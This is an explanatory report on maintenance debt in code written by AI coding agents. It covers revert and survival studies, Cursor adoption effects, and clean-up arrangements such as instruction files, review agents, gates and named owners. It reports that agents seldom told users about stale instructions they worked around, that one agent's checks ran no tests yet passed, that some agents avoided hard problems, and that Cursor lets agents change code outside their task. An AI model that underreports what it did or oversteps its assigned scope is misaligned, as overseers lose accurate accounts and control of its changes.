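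Outdated standing instructions can affect many more sessions, because the harness loads them every time. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) tested three outdated lines from the instruction files of real projects. They gave two models in Claude Code bugs to fix in those projects, with each line left as it was, corrected or removed. The agents fixed the bug in nearly all of the 732 runs, whichever version of the line they had.

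The extra work was clearest when a line named the wrong folder for a project's tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about 7.8 tool calls with that line and 5.8 with the corrected one. In 19 of its 40 runs with the uncorrected line, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests at all. The harness still reported success because a second command, which the agent had used to shorten the output, worked. The other model's results varied too much to show a difference.

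Another of the lines pointed to a file that had moved, but no agent looked for the file because none of the bugs required it. The outdated line caused no extra work, just as ugly code causes none when nobody touches it.

Agents followed an outdated line in an instruction file in 133 runs. They usually worked around the problem within a few calls, but they told the user about it in only 21 of those runs. Correcting the wrong folder in the test command would have taken a one-line edit, but no agent in the 732 runs changed an instruction file, so the next session would start with the same error.

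## Evidence from working repositories and companies

Studies of working projects are closer to what an owner experiences than most benchmarks, where nobody reviews an agent's code before the next task starts. In these projects, people decide which jobs to give an agent, reject some of its patches, edit others and keep the rest for months or years. But the researchers didn't assign the tasks, so agents and people may have been doing different kinds of work.

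### Five agents compared with human contributors

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents with 4,027 from people, all in public GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents ran older models than today's. For each merged pull request, Kraishan took the file it changed most, counted the commits to that file over the next 90 days and searched their messages for reverts (commits that undo earlier ones). The revert rate for people was 11.5%.

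| Agent | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days | Odds relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people, and in opposite directions. An average for "AI code" would have hidden this.

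Most of the other differences were small. Kraishan measured them with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen agent pull request has a higher value than a randomly chosen human one, minus the chance that it has a lower value. By convention, a delta closer to zero than 0.147 is negligible, and one up to 0.33 is small. Files that Copilot had changed got somewhat fewer later commits (−0.20), and Codex added fewer "TODO" markers and overlong lines (−0.19). In the density of risky security patterns, no agent differed from people by more than 0.05.

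The largest difference in maintenance was for Claude Code, whose files had a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people (−0.33). But Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines and the median human one changed 52, so dividing by size could produce nearly the whole gap. The difference in the raw number of later commits was negligible.

The human pull requests come from 810 repositories that agents also worked in, but only 29% of the agents' pull requests come from those repositories. Codex's low revert rate could therefore reflect easier projects or safer tasks. The search for reverts covered every commit to the file, so it may have included reverts of other people's changes. The quality measures covered only the lines each patch added, so they can't detect whether a new function duplicates one elsewhere in the project.

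### How long agents' code lasts

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracks 648,959 individual lines in 215 repositories until somebody changes or deletes them, comparing agents' lines with people's lines in the same repository. It reports a hazard ratio, which compares how likely agents' lines are to be changed or deleted at any given moment with how likely people's lines are. A ratio below 1 means that the agents' lines last longer.

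The ratio was 0.83 when every pull request counted equally. When every line counted equally, there was no significant difference, because a few very large pull requests dominated the result. Rahman and colleagues give an example with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the lines but affects only 1% of the pull requests.

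Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 repositories up to May 2026. They also found no significant difference in how often agents' and people's lines changed overall (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). But agents' lines received corrective changes, mainly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

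Their results for refactoring are more relevant to design debt. If maintainers couldn't tolerate the structure of the agents' code, they should be refactoring it more often. The estimated refactoring rate was 25% lower for agents' lines, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A lower rate could mean that the structure was acceptable, or that nobody was fixing its problems.

Projects differed greatly. In projects where the share of pull requests merged without review was 10 percentage points higher, agents' lines changed roughly 6% more often relative to people's. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that reviewers catch some problems before other people have to deal with them.

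Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) then ran 88 versions of the analysis on their own data in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, varying choices such as how to track a line and whether to count lines or pull requests. For Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code together, agents' code lasted longer in 24 of 44 versions, and there was no significant difference in 19. For Devin, 40 of 44 versions showed no significant difference, but in comparisons within repositories the sample was too small to detect a difference of less than about threefold.

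They also checked the finding about corrective changes using two ways of identifying bug fixes. Agents' lines had a 32% lower rate of correction than people's when keyword rules identified the fixes, but a 37% higher rate when a language model labelled them. Neither result was significant, so the 49% figure needs some caution.

People still do much of this maintenance. Rahman and colleagues found that humans made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code. Xia and Miller found a far higher share for agents, at nearly half of the agent-written lines that were changed. Their data extend five months later, when agents were doing more of the work, which may explain part of the gap.

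A line of code's survival is weak evidence of its quality. It may last because it's good, because nobody needs that feature, or because developers are afraid to change the file. For example, both copies of the shop's discount rule would survive until the discount changed.

### Issues that a code checker can find

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked known flaws instead of lines of code. They ran code checkers on the files before and after each of 302,579 AI-written commits in 6,299 repositories. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. Most issues were code smells, such as an unused variable or an instruction to ignore every error.

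In the latest version of each repository, 22.7% of the issues remained. The share was almost the same for issues more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those under three months old (21.3%), which suggests that people tend to remove issues early if they remove them at all. The other 77% weren't all deliberate repairs, because an issue also counts as gone if somebody deleted the code around it.

The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show that AI tools leave more problems behind than people do. The same commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added more errors in behaviour and more security issues than they removed.

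### Projects that adopted Cursor

Patches that look acceptable one at a time can still make a project harder to work on. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) therefore studied whole projects before and after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They matched 806 GitHub projects that added a Cursor configuration file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that never had one, and compared how the two groups changed over the same months.

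The gain in speed was large but brief. In the first month, adopters made 55.4% more commits than expected and added three to five times as many lines. In the second month, commits were up by 14.5%, and after that there was no significant gain. The changes in the code itself lasted:

| Measure | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +28.6% |
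| Code checker warnings | +30.3% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |

Warnings and complexity are totals for the whole project, so they tend to rise as it grows. In a second model with stronger controls for growth, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings and increased complexity by 9%. Most of the extra warnings therefore seem to come from having more code.

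The second model also comes close to measuring the interest on technical debt. When complexity or warnings went up, projects added fewer lines the following month. But complexity would have to rise by roughly 300%, or warnings by roughly 500%, to cancel out the boost from Cursor, and the actual increases were far smaller. He et al. think many developers also became frustrated and stopped using the tool. Lines added is a poor measure of progress here too, since a team that spends a month merging duplicates will add very few.

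A configuration file shows that somebody tried Cursor but not how much anyone used it, and some comparison projects were probably using other AI tools. The effects on warnings and complexity were stronger in projects where the people who edited the configuration file also made most of the commits, which makes coincidence less likely. The projects were mostly small and young, with a median of three contributors and an age of about 17 months.

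### People extending AI-assisted code

The most direct test is to ask people to change the finished code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without AI.

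The second group took about as long and produced code of about the same quality whichever kind of solution they started from. In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% lower with AI. So on this task the assistant saved time without measurably slowing the next developer or lowering the quality of their code.

The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and a developer steered the assistant throughout. An agent working alone might leave different code. Each solution also had to support only one further change, so poor structure had little chance to cause trouble. Part of the quality assessment used CodeHealth, the score from Borg's employer.

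### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3.

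To estimate how much of this was due to AI, they compared each developer with their own earlier output and with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed over the same months. This gave an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest of the rise occurred among all developers at the same time, so the data can't show whether AI caused it.

Quality did not decline on the available measures. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall (2.6 times against 1.8), but without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixed old bugs or new ones.

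Meanwhile, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

Reverts are a reasonable way to count bad changes that people notice quickly, but they would miss most design debt. Suppose a team merges 100 patches. Three crash the program and get reverted, and 20 others duplicate a rule that already exists. The revert rate is 3%, and it would still be 3% if none of the patches had duplicated anything.

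Waiting longer doesn't fix this. If the shop's second discount rule causes a wrong quote six months later, nobody will revert the patch that added it, because that would remove a feature customers are using. Somebody will edit the second copy and record the change as a bug fix. Work on that code would take longer or be needed more often, which a revert count doesn't measure. A fast-growing number of pull requests also lowers the revert rate, since this month's reverts often undo work from earlier months, when there were fewer pull requests.

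He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss maintainability and that they can rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

### GitClear's figures on duplication and refactoring

The best-known numbers on duplication come from GitClear, which sells tools for analysing code history and uses its findings to promote itself. GitClear (2025) describes its research as proof of the risk companies take with assistants that "only add code". The company benefits from worrying results, though that doesn't make them wrong.

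GitClear measures refactoring by "moved" code, which GitClear (2024) defines as lines cut and pasted into a new file or into a new function in the same file. The company reports on its page *AI Research Background* that moved lines fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to under 10% in its 2025 study of 211 million lines.

This is a share, so it can fall without anyone refactoring less. If a team moves 25 of every 100 lines it changes, then starts adding 150 new lines on top, the share drops to 10% with the same amount of refactoring. The measure also leaves out refactorings that move no lines, such as renaming a variable, which Horikawa and colleagues found more common among agents than among people.

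The figures for duplication vary a lot. According to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, GitClear found that blocks of five or more lines duplicating adjacent code became eight times as frequent during 2024. A later study of 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026, by GitClear and another company, GitKraken, found that duplication had risen by 81% and refactoring of legacy code had fallen by 74% (LeadDev, 2026). An eightfold rise in one year is inconsistent with an 81% rise over three, so the two studies must be measuring different things. Neither number is a general estimate of how much duplication AI causes.

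GitClear's yearly trends also don't identify which code AI wrote. According to the slides in LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025), the figures for AI adoption come from developer surveys. Anything else that changed over those years, such as the mix of projects, could have affected the trends.

In a January 2026 comparison of individual developers, GitClear reported that heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users and 9 times as much churn (code that is soon rewritten). Their churn per unit of durable code was therefore 0.9 to 2.3 times that of non-users. GitClear attributes part of the difference in output to the kind of developer who uses AI most.

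Rahman and colleagues tested the idea behind GitClear's earlier churn figures, that AI-written code is soon thrown away. Within two weeks of merging, people or agents had changed 12.0% of Devin's lines, 8.3% of other agents' lines and 9.6% of lines written by people, so agents' code was not, in general, quickly rewritten.

### Whether the field studies and experiments agree

The evidence on complexity is fairly consistent. In SlopCodeBench, agents' programs became more eroded as they grew, and projects that adopted Cursor became more complex even after allowing for their size. The evidence on duplication is less consistent. Copying was the main source of added verbosity in SlopCodeBench, but the Cursor study found no significant rise in duplication. Its code checker usually doesn't count copies shorter than 10 statements or 100 tokens, so it would have missed something as small as the shop's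 discount rule.

In controlled comparisons, agents solved about 5 or 6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from agent-written code than from human-written code. But developers in the *Echoes of AI* experiment did about equally well with either, and most field studies found that agents' code needed about as much later work as people's.

Selection could account for much of this. In SWE-Maintain, the disadvantage nearly disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests. A maintainer who runs the tests would reject much of the failing code before merging it. People also repair agents' patches. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 merged agent pull requests and found substantial changes by both an agent and a person in 22% of them. Field studies therefore mostly describe code that reviewers have already screened and sometimes repaired, which adds to the reviewers' work.

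The age of the project matters as well. At the company that doubled its pull requests, using AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated gain was 12% and not statistically significant. Accumulated debt could be the reason, but the older code also uses different technology, including a Ruby core from 2012. The number of repositories doubled during the study, to more than 1,000, so much of the agents' work went into code that was only months old, and nobody has yet maintained agent-written code for as long as the company has maintained its Ruby core.

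## Ways to get debt repaid without asking each time

An owner can make cleanup a standing requirement, for example by putting it in a file that agents always read or adding a check that every patch has to pass. This is more reliable than adding "and tidy up whatever you find" to every request, because people forget, and nobody is there to add it when an agent runs on a timer.

| Arrangement | What starts the clean-up | Who checks it | Main cost | Evidence |
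|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | A rule the agent reads during another task | Whoever reviews that task | Space in every session, and upkeep | Experiments and correlations |
| Review before merging | A finished patch | Other agents or a person | An extra review of every patch | A few experiments, companies' accounts |
| Separate clean-up agent | A timer or a standing role | Whoever reviews its pull requests | Searches that may find nothing | Mostly companies' accounts |
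| Merge gate | A failed check | A program | Blocked work and false alarms | Companies' accounts, indirect experiments |
| Named owner | A person's judgement | The same person | Working time | Company rules and one correlation |

To see what each arrangement would catch, suppose the shop still has its two copies of the members' discount. A user asks an agent to show prices in the shopping basket. The agent finds the lines it needs in `quote_total` and copies them:

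```python
def basket_total(basket):
    price = basket.subtotal
    if basket.customer.is_member:
        price = price * 0.9
    return price
```

The basket shows the right price and every test passes, but the discount rule is now in three places.

### Instruction files

The easiest way to get an agent to repay debt without being asked each time is to add a line requesting it to AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of these files, found that 98.2% of projects' instructions contain at least one rule and 74.4% contain rules about code conventions or quality.

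What the rules achieve is less clear. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents follow the files' instructions well, and so test and explore more thoroughly, but don't perform significantly better on their tasks. But a rule against duplication should mostly help with later tasks, which this result doesn't cover.

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) sorts projects that adopted coding agents into four levels by the AI configuration they keep in the repository. Agents sped up development at every level, but the loss of quality was almost entirely in projects with no configuration. The paper notes that this is a correlation. A team that writes down its rules is probably careful in other ways too, and those habits may explain the difference. In Orlanski and colleagues' quality-prompt experiment, standing instructions made the agents' initial code cleaner but mostly didn't slow its decline afterwards.

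The wording of the instruction may matter. *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's account of experiments with large groups of agents at Cursor, reports that "No TODOs, no partial implementations" worked better than telling agents to remember to finish. This is a practitioner's impression, but it fits the SlopCodeBench results, where the prompt listing bad habits reduced erosion more than the one asking for refactoring.

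Long files cause their own problems. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand. The team first put all its guidance in one big AGENTS.md, which took up space the agent needed for the task and the code, and filled with outdated rules because people stopped maintaining it. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, plans and known technical debt. A recurring agent looks for documents that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to correct them. Without a check like this, errors can last. The agents that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied worked around outdated instructions and never corrected them.

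An instruction file can act earlier than any other method, because it can stop the agent from writing the third copy. A general line such as "avoid duplication" might not be enough, since the agent may take the two existing copies as a sign that duplication is acceptable. "Get members' prices from `member_price`" is much clearer, but somebody first has to notice those copies and create the function.

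### A review before merging

The next chance to get debt repaid comes after the agent finishes the patch. On Lopopolo's team, Codex reviews its own changes, asks other agents for reviews and keeps revising until every reviewing agent approves. People may review the patch too, but the team doesn't require it.

Whether a review catches the third copy depends on what the reviewer reads. A reviewer that reads only the patch sees `basket_total` as a short, clear function, but one that searches the whole project for `is_member` will find the other two copies in seconds. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes trying several kinds of reviewer at Cursor. Some read the first agent's full transcript, some only its output, and some only the codebase. No single kind caught everything. Lin suspects that using them together did a lot to maintain quality, and notes that a review costs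 much less than the work it checks.

A program can also show the agent which code needs work. Agents reworked most of the functions flagged by the feedback tool that Chapados and colleagues tested. The tool needs no special training or hidden tests, so an owner could use something similar. But it flags only complex functions, so it would miss `basket_total`, which has a complexity of 2.

Planning before writing code can prevent some duplication, and it also seemed to help GPT-5.2 on CodeTaste. In Cursor's newer system, planning agents make the design decisions themselves and have to ensure that the same question isn't settled separately in two parts of the project. In one run of the older system, agents building a database had created three separate packages for SQL, the language people use to query it.

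All these steps add work to every patch, including the many that need no clean-up.

### Separate agents for cleaning up

An owner can leave ordinary tasks unchanged and have another agent look for problems. Lopopolo's team adopted this approach after trying to clean up by hand. Codex copied the repository's existing patterns, including poor ones, so the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". For the original three engineers together, that was more than half of one full-time job, and the manual cleanup didn't scale as the code grew.

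The team then wrote down a set of "golden principles", such as using shared packages instead of writing a new helper function each time. Background Codex tasks regularly look for violations, update a quality grade for each part of the product and open small refactoring pull requests. Most of these take less than a minute to review and can merge automatically. Lopopolo argues that reducing technical debt continuously in small amounts is almost always better than letting it build up. This resembles floss refactoring, except that the refactoring arrives in its own pull requests.

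OpenAI sells Codex, and Lopopolo gives no figures for the debt before and after the change. The change did free the engineers' Fridays, which saves time if the background tasks do the job as well as the engineers did. Lopopolo says the team doesn't know how well the architecture of a fully agent-written system will stay coherent over years.

A weekly search for duplicates could find the shop's third copy within seven days, but another agent might make a fourth in the meantime. The search also costs money even when it finds nothing. Suppose each search costs $3 and one in four leads to a useful merge. At the earlier figures of $2 for the refactoring and $1 for a minute of review, each merge costs $15. If a merge saves $0.50 per later change, it pays for itself after 30 changes. If every search leads to five merges, each costs $3.60 and pays for itself after eight changes. A search therefore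 makes more sense in a large, busy repository than in a small one.

It takes no more than a minute to check that three functions contain the same lines, but it may take longer to find out whether the shop wants all three to change together.

The strongest evidence for scheduled clean-up comes from Google, where reviewers accepted nearly all of the agents' proposals to remove obsolete "TODO" comments. That job is much narrower than refactoring, because deleting a comment doesn't involve choosing a design.

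### The C compiler and its design critic

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project in which Anthropic gave agents a wider role. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

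Carlini found that the agents often duplicated code the project already had, so he told one agent to merge any duplicates it found. He told another to criticise the design as a Rust developer would and make structural changes. Other agents worked on speed and documentation. He judged the quality of the final code reasonable but nowhere near an expert's.

Lattner (2026), who has spent a long career building compilers, reviewed the result in *The Claude C Compiler*. He calls it "a competent textbook implementation" and considers it real progress, but he thinks several design choices suit the tests better than general use. To make the output faster, the optimiser reads the finished assembly code back in as text, whereas a conventional compiler would optimise its internal representation of the program. Lattner also found the code generators poorly divided into parts. The compiler doesn't appear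 to read the system's standard header files, so the pieces its tests need are written into it. He expects this to stop it from working well on programs outside its tests, and says its bug tracker appears to confirm that.

The compiler ended up with serious design flaws even though one agent's job was to look for them. The flaws might have been worse without that agent, but nobody built the same compiler without it to compare. The job of the agent that merged duplicate code was easier to define. On CodeTaste, too, agents did best when the request pointed to one obvious change.

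### Gates

A gate is an automatic check that a change must pass before it joins the shared code. The simplest gate runs all the earlier tests. In SWE-Maintain, inherited test failures accounted for most of the harm that agents' code did to later work, so this gate addresses the best-documented problem.

Carlini added a gate late in the compiler project, when new features kept breaking old ones. He says it let the agents test their work better, but he doesn't give failure rates from before and after. A gate can block a broken patch, but an agent still has to write one that works, and Carlini reports that new features and fixes often broke existing ones when he tried to remove the compiler's last limitations.

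*AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns that code and tests written in the same model context may share the same mistakes. The agent that wrote `basket_total` might also write a test that expects 10% off. If the shop later raises the discount to 15% and nobody updates the basket, that test will still pass. A better test would check that a member sees the same price in the basket as in a quote. It would fail as soon as the prices differed, though that could be a year after the agent wrote the third copy of the discount.

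Gates can also check code structure. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found frequent duplicated values and overly complex functions in agents' bug fixes. It recommends checking for both alongside the tests, but didn't trial this. A complexity limit wouldn't stop `basket_total`, and neither would a duplicate detector that ignores copies shorter than ten statements.

The shop could add a custom rule that allows only one file, `pricing.py`, to read `is_member`. The rule would reject the third copy before it was merged. It would also reject the two existing copies if they were in other files, so the shop would have to move or exempt them first. Lopopolo's team uses rules of this kind to control which parts of its product can depend on which others, and its error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix the problem.

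Every rule also needs maintenance. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) is a case study of one developer's rules for coding agents, with a record of 118 failures. The automatic guardrails caused problems of their own. One false alarm came back weeks later, and a background job that the developer added to keep agents from editing old copies of files led to new failures.

Strict gates work less well when there are many agents. When Lin required every commit at Cursor to be completely correct, a single typo could stop the whole system. Agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor began to accept a small, steady number of errors instead. Lin suggests keeping a separate, clean version for release, which an agent regularly checks and repairs.

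If 1% of changes broke something, Cursor's system would produce a new fault every six minutes at its peak of about 1,000 changes an hour. Carlini's agents averaged about six sessions an hour, so at one change per session they would produce a fault about every 17 hours, and stopping everything to fix it would be much less disruptive. Lopopolo also uses few blocking gates, because corrections take little effort and waiting holds up a lot of work, but says this would be irresponsible for a team producing less code.

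### Cursor's browser

The Cursor system that made 1,000 changes an hour was building a web browser. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes no role that was mainly for cleaning up. The closest was an "integrator", which controlled quality and resolved conflicts between agents' changes. Lin says it caused more bottlenecks than it solved, and Cursor removed it.

When the agents stalled, it was often because of how they worked together. In the first version, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. Twenty of them got about as much done as two or three. They avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes, so work went on for long periods without progress. Separating the planning agents from the coding agents solved most of these problems.

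Lin says the design was also a problem, because an early browser built without JavaScript support ended up with an architecture that couldn't grow into a full browser. He blames the original instructions. In a later run with better instructions, the agents split the project into many separate packages. This badly broke the code, but they had it working again within days. They then spent much less time waiting for the code to compile and got several times as much done. This is one of the few reports of agents carrying out a large restructuring and benefiting from it, although the instructions changed at the same time.

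Outside reviewers criticized the published code. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which put it in the bottom 5% of systems the company sees, and 2.1 for architecture. The company estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a codebase rated 4. It sells the tool that produced these scores, and it based the estimate on its general model without timing any changes to the browser. R&D World quotes Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the browser engine Servo, calling the code "a tangle of spaghetti". Lin says that new agents could still understand the code and make meaningful progress. Both views could be right, since an agent can make progress in bad code while taking longer over each change.

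By July 2026, Cursor had built clean-up into its system. According to Lin, agents can now flag a file that has grown too large, and the system blocks new changes to it while an outside agent splits it up. Cursor had also noticed that agents avoid changing a project's core code even when it needs changing, a habit Lin thinks they learned from working in projects with people. An agent that thinks a core change is worthwhile may now make it, even outside its own task, and leave a comment explaining why. Code that relies on the old design stops compiling, and the agents responsible for that code read the comment and adapt their parts. Agents therefore have standing permission to refactor on their own judgement, which most coding products discourage.

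Cursor tested the old and new systems by having each build a version of the SQLite database from its manual, with the same models and the same time limit. With Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' changes in less than two hours, before Cursor paused it. The new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. With Fable 5 planning and a cheaper model writing the code, both systems eventually passed the full test suite, but the old one's database engine was 64,305 lines long and the new one's was 9,908.

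This comparison has better numbers than most companies' accounts. But Cursor changed planning, reviews, conflict handling and version control at once, so the comparison can't show how much splitting large files helped. It also doesn't test whether the shorter code is easier to extend.

### Cheap improvements still need someone to notice them

Willison considers shipping worse code with agents a choice. He argues for zero tolerance of minor flaws because agents make them easy to fix, and he applies the same argument to files that have grown to several thousand lines and interfaces that missed an important case.

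In each of his examples, somebody has already seen the flaw. *AI Won't Refactor Your Web Component* (Schwab, 2026) describes a case where nobody had. Schwab was using agents to build a simple chat box for a web page, then asked for ways to create images, videos and emails. The agents kept adding branches to the same component, and none told him that the design was wrong. He eventually worked out what the different uses had in common and decided to give each its own component, after which the agents were useful again.

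This is one developer's account, and the agents were building the features he had asked for. It doesn't show whether an agent would have found the problem if he had asked for a design review. Carlini and Lopopolo both give agents that sort of job. But the low scores on CodeTaste suggest agents find it harder to identify the right change than to make it, so making repairs easier won't help much with flaws nobody has spotted.

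In Willison's method, a person chooses the change and judges the pull request. He also recommends a practice from the company Every, which ends each project by reviewing what worked and writing it down for future agents. If someone at the shop notices the third copy, such a review could turn the discovery into a permanent rule. Cursor has tried something similar with a short guide that the agents write themselves. Lin suggests training models to write better notes for their successors, which is related to rewarding success on future tasks.

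### A person who answers for the code

Some companies make a particular person responsible for AI-assisted code. At Modular, a software company, Lattner expects engineers to take responsibility for the design and long-term maintainability of the code they produce with AI, and to understand it as deeply as code they wrote by hand. Amazon now requires a senior engineer to approve junior engineers' AI-assisted changes, after a jump in outages that The Pragmatic Engineer attributes to Amazon's AI agents. That rule is a response to failures that customers notice, but it may also catch design debt if the senior engineer looks for it.

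Little research has measured rules like these. The closest evidence is the correlation Xia and Miller found between unreviewed merges and later changes to agents' code. The rules also depend on people having enough time. At the company that doubled its pull requests, a growing share merged without human review. A senior engineer who has to approve dozens of patches a week may barely read them.

In the shop example, a named owner might recognise the discount rule in the basket patch and ask for one shared function the same day. If she misses it, she still gets the complaint when the basket shows the wrong price, which gives her a reason to merge all three copies. But an agent asked to fix the basket may correct only that copy.
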